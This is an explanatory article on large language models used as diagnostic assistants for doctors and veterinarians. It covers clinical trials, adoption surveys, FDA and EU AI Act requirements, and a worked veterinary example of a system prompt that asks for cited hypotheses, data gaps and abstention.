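# Language models as diagnostic assistants in human and veterinary medicine: hypotheses, record citations, data gaps and their effect on clinicians

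## What is a language-model diagnostic assistant?

A language-model diagnostic assistant is software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to help a doctor or veterinarian diagnose a patient. The clinician types in a case or supplies it through a connection to the patient's file. The assistant returns text that lists possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, tests that might distinguish them, and sometimes a warning. Chatbots that give a diagnosis directly to a patient or a pet's owner are a different product with different risks, even when they use the same model.

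Language-model diagnostic assistants are recent. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a general chatbot, and many clinicians still use the general version. Some developers have since added instructions for clinical work. These tell the model to offer hypotheses instead of a final diagnosis, cite the record entry behind each claim, state its uncertainty, flag missing or contradictory data, and decline to guess. It is unclear how well models follow these instructions, and whether clinicians make different decisions when models do follow them.

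### The clinical task

Suppose an eleven-year-old cat has lost a kilogram in three months despite eating more than ever. An overactive thyroid, diabetes or one of several bowel diseases, including lymphoma, could explain this. Clinicians call the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings the differential diagnosis. Each condition on the list is a hypothesis, with findings for and against it and, ideally, a test that would confirm it or rule it out. For this cat, blood tests for thyroid hormone and glucose would narrow the list considerably. If nobody has run the thyroid test, the missing result is a data gap, which is information that is absent from the record and could change the decision.

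A useful differential diagnosis ranks conditions by likelihood but also includes unlikely ones that would be disastrous to miss. Clinicians revise the list as results arrive.

### What the model does with a case

A language model continues text. It breaks the text it receives into short pieces called tokens, calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings, which developers adjust by training the model first on enormous amounts of text and then on examples of helpful answers. *ChatGPT in veterinary medicine* (Chu, 2024) explains the abbreviation GPT in similar terms. The model is "generative" because it produces new text, "pre-trained" because it has already been trained on text and code, and a "transformer" after its type of neural network, which handles language especially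 well.

Given an old, hungry cat that is losing weight, the model makes the word "hyperthyroidism" probable because that word so often appears near such descriptions in the textbooks, papers and web pages it was trained on. The model does not look up the disease or examine the animal, unless the developer has added software that does so. It usually chooses each token partly at random, so entering the same case twice can produce somewhat different lists of possible diagnoses.

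Hospitals have long used prediction models, which take fixed inputs and return a result such as a patient's risk of dying within 30 days. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) distinguishes these from language models by their output. A prediction model estimates a class or probability that its builders defined beforehand, whereas a language model generates text that depends on the context, so one system can extract facts from notes, summarise a record, propose a differential diagnosis and answer follow-up questions as results come in. The review also cautions that retrieving medical knowledge and reasoning reliably about a patient are different abilities, which applies to all of these uses.

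The model works from a single stretch of text called the prompt. The clinician supplies part of it. Another part is the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer gives the model before any case is entered. Clinicians usually cannot see these instructions. A system prompt for a diagnostic assistant might tell the model to write for a qualified veterinarian, list at least three hypotheses and name the record entry each one is based on.

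Instructions to a language model are written in ordinary language. They change which words are probable but do not bind the model as program code would. Chu reports a small veterinary example in which researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract body condition scores, which measure how fat or thin an animal is, from consultation notes. Their prompt explained the dataset's layout, gave the two scales on which vets write the score (such as 6/9 or 3.5/5) and specified the output format. The model identified overweight animals with high precision, but it mistook some lameness scores, which vets also commonly write as fractions, for body condition scores. The researchers thought a better-worded prompt could fix this. Developers usually respond to such faults by rewording the prompt, but somebody has to notice the fault first.

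### Records, retrieval and written cases

A patient record is everything a practice or hospital holds on one patient, including consultation notes, test results, prescriptions, letters and scans. Much of it is repetitive and some of it is wrong. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes out-of-date medication lists and suspected diagnoses that later readers take for confirmed ones. A model's answer can match what such a record says and still be wrong about the patient.

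A long record may exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, and models may handle very long prompts poorly, so developers often use retrieval. Software cuts the record into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the clinician's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest and adds them to the prompt for the model to use. Suppose a colleague gave the hungry cat a long-acting steroid injection two months ago. Steroids can bring on diabetes in cats, but if the search misses the entry, perhaps because the colleague wrote only a brand name, the model will answer as if the injection had never happened.

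The same method works on medical literature. VetClinPathGPT, a tutor for veterinary students, provides information only from authorised textbooks and the eClinPath website, according to *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners’ medical questions*. Restricting the sources lets readers check answers against them, but does not guarantee that the generated sentence agrees with the retrieved passage.

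Most experiments on diagnostic assistants give clinicians or the model a vignette, a short written case that stands in for a real patient, instead of an untidy medical record. Vignettes make comparison fair because everyone gets the same facts and the researchers know the right answer. But the person who wrote the vignette has already chosen which facts to include, and making that choice is a large part of a real consultation. Barone and colleagues raise a similar concern about published diagnostic puzzles, which differ from the incomplete records that clinicians build up as they go.

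### Three forms of the tool

The simplest form is a chatbot that the clinician consults. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. The use they mentioned most often was generating differential diagnoses. The trainees typically worked out their own ideas first, then checked with the chatbot for anything they had missed. "So I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one of them said. Most used their own devices and freely available applications, chiefly ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service, so nobody at the practice had written the system prompt.

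When a clinician consults a chatbot, the answer depends on what the clinician types. Barone and colleagues describe an analysis of physicians' chat logs that found four habits: pasting in the entire case, copying selected parts, writing their own summary, and running short searches. None of the four was associated with higher scores. With any of them, the answer can't be based on a fact the clinician leaves out.

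A record-reading tool connects the model to the patient record, so the clinician no longer has to remember the relevant entry. The clinician can ask whether the patient has ever had a raised potassium, when the weight loss began, or who stopped the anticoagulant and why. The answer depends on the tool finding the right entry and on that entry being correct. Summaries can also hide unresolved inconsistencies in the record. Barone and colleagues argue that a readable summary that does this may be worth less than a longer one that shows the inconsistency.

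A background checker runs without the clinician asking it a question. At moments the developer has chosen, such as when the doctor enters a diagnosis or a prescription, the software sends the current notes to the model and shows a warning if the output indicates a problem. AI Consult, which the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health runs inside its record software, works this way. A checker can reach clinicians who feel no doubt and so would never have opened a chatbot. The threshold for warnings is hard to set, because clinicians learn to dismiss frequent warnings but may take the absence of a warning as approval if the checker rarely interrupts. A single program may both answer questions about the record and run background checks.

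Computer programs that give medical advice are much older than language-model assistants. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN to advise on severe infections. It used several hundred rules of the form "if these findings are present, then this organism is likely", and users could ask to see the rule behind a conclusion. Many record systems still use rules, such as one that shows an alert when a doctor prescribes amoxicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. Anyone with access can read such a rule and correct mistakes in it, and the same input always gives the same result. But rules cover only what their writers foresaw, and they generally need data in coded fields. A language model accepts free text about nearly any condition, but it contains no corresponding rule to read. If a user asks why it suggested lymphoma, it generates a plausible explanation, but this is more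 text produced in the same way, not a record of the calculation that led to the suggestion.

### Four failures the designs address

A language model can invent facts, an error known as hallucination. Asked about the cat, it might write that the thyroid hormone level was high when no one had measured it, or cite a nonexistent journal article to support a treatment. Chu stresses the confident tone of such output, which is much of the problem because an invented laboratory value looks exactly like a real one.

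Overconfidence is certainty beyond what the evidence supports. An example is model output that rules out a clot in a breathless patient's lungs because the chest X-ray was normal, though a normal X-ray cannot rule one out. Barone and colleagues observe that a well-written answer can make a difficult case seem settled even when the input was incomplete. They also distinguish a clinician's degree of belief in a judgment from the score or phrase that a model attaches to its output. Both are called "confidence", but neither shows that the judgment is right.

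Early fixation means settling on one diagnosis and then reading every later finding as support for it. For example, a seventy-year-old man arrives with sudden flank pain, someone writes "kidney stone" in the notes, and nobody checks for a leaking aortic aneurysm, which can cause the same pain. Doctors made this mistake long before computers, but a language model can make it worse, because a question that already mentions a kidney stone makes the model more likely to write about kidney stones.

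The remaining failure is automation bias, the user's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor who suspects meningitis might drop the lumbar puncture because the assistant put migraine at the top of its list. A vet might also overlook a dangerous dose because the checker gave no warning. Habitual distrust doesn't solve the problem, because the clinician then rejects correct suggestions too. Barone and colleagues say the aim should be selective reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The obstacle, one of the German trainees told Dreher and colleagues, is that a doctor already has to know a certain amount to notice an error.

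### How many clinicians use them

Use has grown fast, though the figures depend on which uses a survey counts. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, surveyed 1,004 British general practitioners in January 2026 and found that 52% used generative AI in clinical practice. The figure was 20% in 2024, and *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* put it at 25% in 2025. Most of the use was for letters and consultation notes. Of the 522 users, 145 used it for differential diagnosis, or about 14% of everyone surveyed. Among users, 47% of locums, who move between practices, used it this way, compared with 21% of partners. The sample consisted of doctors who happened to answer on one professional website, so the percentages may not hold for the whole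 profession.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians used at least one AI tool in practice and 17% used one for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gave a total of 81%, which includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The survey did not separate language models from other kinds of diagnostic AI.

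Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed 271 million queries to OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature (reported in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*). Active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of physicians' queries, and treatment and management for 33.1%. About 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics, where surgeons are presumably less able to spot a wrong answer. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data.

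The highest figure for AI use in veterinary medicine comes from *The State of AI in Veterinary Medicine* (2026), a survey that the software company Digitail started and the American Animal Hospital Association ran in July and August 2026. Of 1,730 veterinary professionals in the United States and Canada, 83.7% used AI of some kind, up from 39.2% in 2024. Record-keeping was by far the most common use, ahead of diagnostic uses such as interpreting radiographs. *2026 Veterinary Market Survey Results* (2026), from the trade publication Clinician's Brief, asked about diagnosis directly. In March 2026, 16% of its respondents reported AI diagnostic assistance in their practice, and 51% reported AI-written records. In Britain, the British Veterinary Association's *1 in 5 vets is already using artificial intelligence in daily work* (2025) found that 21% of vets used AI of any kind, most often to read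 radiographs and laboratory results. None of the three surveys reports language models separately from image-reading software, so they cannot show how many veterinarians ask a language model for a differential diagnosis.

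## Should the model support the clinician or decide by itself?

Doctors at one German hospital agreed almost unanimously that the model should only support them. In *Physicians’ acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, Stalp, Schneider and colleagues (2026) surveyed 29 of the 38 physicians in the obstetrics and gynaecology department at Hannover Medical School about language models that recommend cancer treatment. On a scale from 1 (no agreement) to 7 (full agreement), the median answer was 7 for the statement that such tools should only support the physician, who keeps the final decision, and 1 for adopting a recommendation without checking it. The survey was small, concerned treatment rather than diagnosis, and did not test whether patients do better when the physician decides. Stalp and colleagues also suspect that respondents tended to agree with any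 statement they were given, although that tendency can't explain the median of 1.

### The case for a supporting role

Only the clinician examines the patient. A note that reads "abdomen tender" leaves out how the patient's face changed when the doctor pressed, and a dog that limps across the car park may walk normally in the consulting room. Clinicians also know things that nobody wrote down, such as that a patient skips tablets when money is short. The clinician must realise that such facts matter before typing them in for the model, and realising this is part of making the diagnosis.

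This argument shows that a person has to collect the findings, but not that the same person should weigh them. A model could prompt a doctor to collect the missing findings one at a time, and then decide by itself. Anyone who thinks the model should only support the clinician must also argue that clinicians weigh the findings better than the model does, or at least that they catch enough of its mistakes to make up for the correct answers they reject. Only experiments can settle whether that is true.

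The other main argument is legal. A regulator can take away a doctor's licence and a patient can sue the doctor, whereas a language model has no licence. If the doctor has to answer for the decision, it seems reasonable that the doctor should make it. But this argument holds only if the doctor can check what the model proposes, because otherwise she takes the blame for something she did not control.

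Doctors also disagree about how uncertain their legal position is. In the Hannover survey, the median answer on uncertainty over legal accountability was 5, and the middle half of the answers spanned the whole scale. The same physicians strongly favoured requiring a human co-signature on every recommendation. A signature may help to establish who is answerable, but it does not improve the check that the signatory made beforehand.

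### A trial in which the model did better alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the result that most strongly challenges the case for a supporting role. The trial ran in November and December 2023 with GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so the scores are out of date. The participants were 50 US physicians, 26 fully trained and 24 in residency, and 44 of the 50 worked in internal medicine. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT Plus alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. Everyone had one hour for up to six vignettes.

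The vignettes described real patients and came from a set of 105 cases that earlier researchers had used in the 1990s to evaluate computer diagnosis. Nobody had released the set publicly, so the cases should not have been in GPT-4's training data. Goh and colleagues also replaced giveaway terms with plain descriptions. For example, they described "livedo reticularis", a skin sign that narrows the diagnosis considerably, as a purple, red, lacy rash.

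For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave one point for each plausible diagnosis and up to two points for each of the other items. The main outcome was the percentage of available points earned.

Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% per case, and physicians without it had 74%. After statistical adjustment, access to GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to 8, so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. Its estimated advantage over physicians without it was 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30.

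The model alone had the highest score in the trial, but physicians with access to it scored, as a group, barely higher than colleagues without access. All 22 physicians with access whose chat logs survived had used the model. These results challenge the view that a doctor and a model together must do better than either alone. If the purpose of human oversight is to improve the answer, the physicians seem to have lost most of the improvement the model could have provided. A critic could conclude that every instruction to leave the decision to the doctor causes some patients to miss out on a correct diagnosis.

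### How far the result reaches

The trial doesn't fully support that conclusion. A vignette might describe chest pain that gets worse when the patient lies flat and eases when he leans forward, which suggests inflammation around the heart. In a clinic, the patient says that his chest hurts, and somebody has to think of asking about posture. GPT-4 was given such details and didn't have to ask for them. Goh and colleagues make this point and warn against treating their results as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight. But the physicians read the same vignettes, so being given these details can't explain why they did worse.

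The scoring may explain part of that. The physicians spent roughly nine minutes on each case, and in that time they had to type out even the findings against diagnoses they considered unlikely. A blank box earned no points, even if the doctor could have filled it. A language model fills in every box, so some of the 16 points may reflect how much was written. Still, the grid records the reasons for and against each hypothesis, which a supporting tool is supposed to improve, and it would be odd to dismiss it only because the model did well. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better final diagnosis, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether access helped on that measure.

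The model's score also comes from only 18 answers, because the researchers ran GPT-4 three times on each of six cases. The physicians without access completed 119 cases. The lower end of the interval, 2 points, would be a much less dramatic finding than 16.

Prompting may also explain the gap. Goh and colleagues refined their prompt over several attempts and entered it with the whole vignette and all the questions, while the physicians got no training in prompting. The trial therefore compares GPT-4 used by skilled prompters with GPT-4 used by ordinary physicians. If so, the remedy is to build a good prompt into the software, as Goh and colleagues suggest, and the doctor can keep the final say. They also suggest a chatbot that points out findings that do not fit the proposed diagnoses. In the chat-log analysis that Barone and colleagues describe, no way of entering a case was associated with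 higher scores, which is some evidence against the prompting explanation. Physicians may instead have seen good answers and not believed them. The published scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They also cannot show how often physicians would correct the model's mistakes, because Goh and colleagues, unlike researchers in some other trials, did not plant wrong answers.

A narrower claim still holds. Once someone has collected and recorded the findings, adding a doctor to a model does not guarantee a better answer than the model would give alone, and may produce a worse one. This weakens any argument for the supporting role that assumes the doctor improves the answer, but it does not justify letting a model decide about a patient nobody has examined. Newer models would probably score higher alone on these six cases, but a trial of GPT-4 cannot show whether physicians would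 benefit more from using them.

### What the FDA asks of a design

US law favours the supporting role by regulating it less. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which can include software, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. The FDA published guidance on how it interprets the exemption in 2022 and replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It reissued the new version on 29 January as *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but it shows developers where the agency expects to intervene.

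Software is exempt from the device rules if it meets all four conditions that Congress set. It must not analyse medical images or signals, so an assistant may use a radiologist's written report but not the X-ray. It must work from medical information such as symptoms, test results and practice guidelines. It must make recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

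The FDA accepts a list of diagnostic options as a recommendation, ranked or not, but not a single specific diagnosis. Under the 2026 version, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example closely resembles a language-model diagnostic assistant: software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may present several diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

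In practice, the software has to estimate when the alternatives are that improbable. An overconfident model will drop them when a clinician needs to see them, so a cautious developer would keep the list.

The FDA recommends that developers state in plain language who the tool is for, which data it needs, and how they built and tested it, so that clinicians can independently review its recommendations. The output should also give the relevant facts about the patient and any unknowns, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values. In one of the agency's examples, software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease shows how the patient's data match the criteria in a practice guideline and whether any expected information is missing from the record. The 2026 version of the guidance adds a warning against information overload. It advises developers to put the details that matter most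 for the decision first and make the rest available to those who want it.

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the review condition, reasoning that automation bias grows when the clinician has no time to consider other information. This matters most for programs that run checks in the background. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis remains a device, but one that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low, can be exempt.

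None of this was written specifically for language models. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) is the transcript of an online meeting for industry held in March. The moderator asked how the review condition applies to language models, and an agency official answered that such software may meet it if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations. He did not explain how to judge whether software does this sufficiently, and in reply to another question he said the FDA has no specific recommendations on what usability testing would show it.

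A language model has no readable rule behind its answer, so the most useful basis for review is material outside the model that the clinician can open and read, such as a record entry or guideline passage. Even then, the condition covers what the developer intends and provides, not how many clinicians open the passage.

### What the EU AI Act asks

European Union law requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording as amended to 27 July 2026. The provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, must supply it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, detect unexpected performance and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system safely and "remain aware" of automation bias.

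A doctor can easily ignore a diagnostic assistant's text, but detecting unexpected performance is harder. To notice that a model is doing worse than usual, the doctor must know how well it usually does, and on which kinds of patient. Article 14, if taken seriously, therefore gives developers a reason to publish error rates and to show uncertainty beside each hypothesis.

The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard it is to enforce the duty to keep users aware of automation bias. It also contends that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a hypothetical case, a notice on the login screen warns doctors about over-reliance, but the program prints one diagnosis in large type and the clinic allows six minutes per patient.

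The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that a political agreement of 7 May 2026 kept AI-enabled devices under the Act's high-risk rules. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed those rules because the technical standards and the national bodies for assessing compliance were late. The rules were due to apply to medical devices by 2 August 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The Commission could also narrow the duty before then, because the amending regulation allows it to limit particular requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

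The two sets of rules encourage overlapping but different designs:

| Design feature | FDA guidance | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Several hypotheses | Favours lists; tolerates a single answer if no other is clinically appropriate | No specific requirement |
| Visible evidence | Recommends showing inputs, sources and how they apply to the patient | Overseers must be able to interpret the output |
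| Data gaps | Recommends showing missing, corrupted or unexpected values | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies |
| Time to check | Excludes time-critical uses from the exemption | No specific time limit |
| Rejecting the output | Leaves the final decision to the professional | Overseers must be able to override the output and stop the system |
| Automation bias | Takes it into account when classifying software | Overseers must be able to remain aware of it |

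Neither the FDA's review condition nor Article 14 requires a model to abstain when it has too little information. Both sets of rules also depend heavily on what the developer supplies the software for. A general chatbot that a doctor opens on her own phone may fall outside both, even if she asks it for the same differential diagnosis a specialised product would give. Most of the German trainees Dreher and colleagues interviewed used chatbots in roughly this way.

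## How is a prompt written that keeps the model in a supporting role?

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act supplies wording for a system prompt, so developers write their own. An invented case shows what the wording has to achieve. A nine-year-old dog drinks and urinates more than usual, and its record has three relevant entries:

- Entry 1: the dog stopped taking prednisolone, a steroid, in January.
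- Entry 2: the practice dispensed prednisolone on 20 February.
- Entry 3, dated 3 March: alkaline phosphatase 840 U/L (reference range 20–150), glucose and creatinine normal.

Alkaline phosphatase is an enzyme whose level in the blood rises in liver disease and some hormonal disorders. The record contains no urine test. The vet asks what is wrong with the dog, and a model without special instructions might answer:

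> The increased thirst and urination and the markedly raised alkaline phosphatase point to Cushing's disease. Start trilostane and recheck in two weeks.

In Cushing's disease the body makes too much cortisol, its natural steroid, and trilostane reduces that production. The diagnosis is plausible, because the disease is fairly common in older dogs and fits the findings. But prednisolone also makes dogs thirsty and raises their alkaline phosphatase. If the owner has been giving the February tablets, prednisolone alone could explain the findings. It can also distort the results of cortisol tests for Cushing's disease, because it suppresses the dog's own cortisol production and some laboratory methods measure it as cortisol. A vet who followed the answer might give a cortisol-lowering drug to a dog that was already making too little.

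A short system prompt meant to prevent such an answer could read:

> 1. You assist a qualified veterinarian, who examines the animal and makes every decision. Treat any diagnosis the veterinarian suggests as one more hypothesis.
> 2. Offer up to four hypotheses, never a final diagnosis or a treatment. For each, list the findings for it, the findings against it and the test that would settle it.
> 3. After every statement about this patient, give the number of the record entry. If the statement comes from the veterinarian's question, write "question" instead.
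> 4. List missing information that could change the decision, most important first.
> 5. List entries that contradict each other, and explain how each version would affect the hypotheses.
> 6. If the record does not settle the diagnosis, say so and name what would settle it. If the record already answers a question, answer it, even if other information is missing.
> 7. Use four headings in this order: contradictions, data gaps, hypotheses, conclusion.

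A model that followed these instructions might produce this:

> **Contradictions**
>
> Prednisolone is recorded as stopped in January (entry 1) but dispensed on 20 February (entry 2). If the dog is taking it, it alone could explain the findings and could make cortisol tests unreliable. If not, Cushing's disease becomes more likely.
>
> **Data gaps**
>
> The record does not show whether the dog has had prednisolone since 20 February, or at what dose. There is also no urine test to show how dilute the urine is or whether there is an infection.
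>
> **Hypotheses**
>
> - **Effect of prednisolone.** For: dispensed 20 February (entry 2); thirst (question); alkaline phosphatase 840 U/L (entry 3). Against: recorded as stopped (entry 1). Deciding step: asking the owner.
> - **Cushing's disease.** For: thirst (question); alkaline phosphatase 840 U/L (entry 3). Against: prednisolone could explain both (entry 2). Deciding test: a cortisol test, once any prednisolone has cleared.
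> - **Kidney or urinary tract disease.** For: thirst (question). Against: normal creatinine (entry 3), though this does not exclude early kidney disease. Deciding test: urinalysis.
>
> **Conclusion**
>
> The diagnosis remains uncertain from this record. The next step is to ask the owner about prednisolone, before testing cortisol.

The vet now makes a phone call instead of writing a prescription. Both entries may be correct, since a colleague could have restarted the drug without writing a note, or the owner could have collected the tablets but not given them.

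### What each clause is for

Clause 1 identifies the vet as the reader and leaves the decision to her. It is meant to reduce automation bias, but its effect is weak because the vet never sees the clause, so it can't remind her to check anything. Its second half is meant to prevent early fixation on a diagnosis, which the vet can trigger by typing "probably Cushing's".

An experiment on human cases suggests that stating a professional role could make this worse. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models 1,035 written cases and had each model give a diagnosis. They then presented a wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. Accuracy after the clinicians' advice was lower in every model, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. In a control with GPT-5-mini, they changed only the description of who gave the advice, and final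 accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours. They did not test a role clause, but a model that adopts a wrong diagnosis from clinicians mentioned in a conversation may also adopt one from the clinician it is told to assist. The vet can avoid the problem by leaving her own suspicion out of the first question.

Clause 2 also works against early fixation, because the model has to give a point against the hypothesis it ranks first. For the dog, that is where the prednisolone appears. The deciding test lets the vet settle which hypothesis is right without trusting the model's ranking.

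The entry numbers in clause 3 help the vet catch hallucinations. If the model invents a cortisol result, it must either omit the entry number or cite an entry that contains no such result, and the vet can spot this in seconds. The numbers also separate facts about this dog, such as "alkaline phosphatase is 840", which need a record entry, from general knowledge, such as "steroids raise alkaline phosphatase", which needs a textbook. Barone and colleagues similarly propose that, in surgical care, the output should keep extracted facts, risk estimates, explanations and recommendations separate and link to the relevant passage or data field.

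Clauses 4 to 6 are mainly aimed at overconfidence. A model can reach a confident answer by silently assuming that missing information is normal, or by choosing one of two conflicting entries. The list of data gaps should reveal these assumptions. The gaps need to be ranked because a model could name twenty missing tests for almost any animal, and the vet needs to know which one to order. Clause 5 also requires the consequences of each contradiction, since a conflict between "stopped" and "dispensed" could easily look like a clerical matter.

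Clause 7 puts contradictions and gaps before hypotheses because each token depends on the text before it. A model that has already written "Cushing's disease" may list only the gaps that fit that diagnosis. A fixed order also lets a regular user find the gaps quickly, which may help against automation bias, and makes the output predictable enough for software to read. The multiple-choice prompt in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) likewise made answers readable by software by requiring the model to place only one letter between two tags at the end.

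### Tests that change one instruction

Medical scoring systems provide the clearest test of the rule for declining to answer. CHADS2, for example, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. An earlier stroke or mini-stroke counts two points. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over count one each, and a total of two or more means high risk. A patient who has had a stroke is therefore at high risk even if the record lacks a blood pressure reading. But if diabetes is the only risk factor found and only blood pressure is unknown, the total could be one or two, so it is impossible to tell whether the patient is at high risk.

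*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 94 cases based on 16 such systems. Some cases were complete, some had gaps that did not affect the answer, and some had gaps that made it undecidable. The models had to choose between "met", "not met" and "unable to determine". One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another added an instruction to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain.

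With the added instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly declined 77% of the undecidable cases, up from 60%. Its score on the incomplete but decidable cases fell from 100% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 50% to 67% on the undecidable cases without losing accuracy on the decidable ones. GPT-5.2 stayed at 57%, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse on both kinds of case. Each percentage is based on roughly thirty cases or fewer, so Claude's gain amounts to about five answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had helped GPT-5.2 much more, since it correctly declined only 11% of the undecidable cases when asked for the judgment alone.

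Watanabe and colleagues conclude that such instructions change how often a model declines overall but do not help it recognise when it should. Of 125 wrong answers given with step-by-step reasoning, 102 came from assuming a plausible value for missing information. These findings support including the second sentence of clause 6, which tells the model to answer what the record already answers. For example, the dog's normal glucose makes untreated diabetes very unlikely, whatever a urine test shows. The experiment did not test such a sentence, so its effect is unknown.

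The wording of the option to decline can also affect how often the model uses it. *CLEAR* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice cases and varied this wording. GPT-5.2 chose the option in more than half the cases when it was worded as an outright rejection of the other answers, but in only a quarter when it was worded as an admission of not knowing. Clause 6 therefore has the model decline with a statement about the record instead of one about its own knowledge. It is a guess that the same wording helps when the model writes a free answer.

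A general warning about uncertainty seems less useful. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added warnings of increasing strength to 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. In the strongest, they told the model that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if uncertain. GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 81% to 80%, and GPT-4o's from 91% to 90%. The researchers conclude that the warnings brought no meaningful improvement.

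Their figures are slightly more favourable than that. With the warning, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were wrong despite a stated confidence above 80% fell from 18% to 13%, and for GPT-4o-mini it fell from 25% to 16%. GPT-5 made few such errors with or without the warning. The questions were also unchanged, so nothing was missing from them and a model had no good reason to lower its stated confidence when told that something might be. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how an instruction to name specific gaps would work on a record that has them.

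Other results suggest that the surrounding text can make a model less likely to follow an instruction to decline. In *ClinTraceBench* (2026), four models received questions that could not be answered from the patient's history, and all four declined less often when they had the full history than when they had only the last visit. Giving a model the option to decline is also not enough. The model in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) declined in only 13% of the cases in which human annotators thought it should.

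### What software can enforce

A prompt makes the requested behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so software can check the output before the vet sees it. For the dog, a simple program could look up every entry number in the answer and reject an answer that cites entry 7, because the record ends at entry 3. It could also confirm that the figure 840 appears in entry 3, but not that the entry supports a diagnosis of Cushing's disease.

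Checks like this catch only some of the errors. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) asked six models 67 veterinary questions and required them to follow each factual statement with an excerpt from a journal article and the article's identifier. Citations to nonexistent articles were rare, at 2.1% for the worst model. The share of excerpts that matched the cited lines word for word ranged from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4, and veterinary annotators judged almost half of the claims unsupported by their excerpts. Two of the researchers work for PrimVeterinary, the company whose question-answering system supplied the questions.

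Software can also reject an answer whose data-gaps field is empty and prompt the model again. This guarantees only that the field contains text, so "further tests may be helpful" would pass. A stricter rule could require the list of gaps to mention a urine test when the complaint is increased drinking and the record holds no urine result. Such a rule has the same strengths and weaknesses as MYCIN's, and somebody has to write one for each complaint. Developers can also enforce the format during generation by blocking any token that would break the required structure.

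A second reader, which can be another model, must judge whether an entry supports a claim. Kartáč and colleagues publish a prompt for such a checker. Software uses a model to help split the answer into single claims, then passes them to the checker with the cited excerpts. The checker must copy each claim exactly, briefly explain its judgment, and return "true" only if a source contains the claim or reasonably implies it. If a passage has no citation, the software marks its claims as unsupported without sending them to the checker.

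The system also rates how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong, from 1 to 5, and weights the claims by that rating. If all five levels were equally common, the claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. A wrong dose of trilostane would therefore count far more than a wrong remark about how the drug works. The software could then warn the vet only about unsupported claims that could do serious harm.

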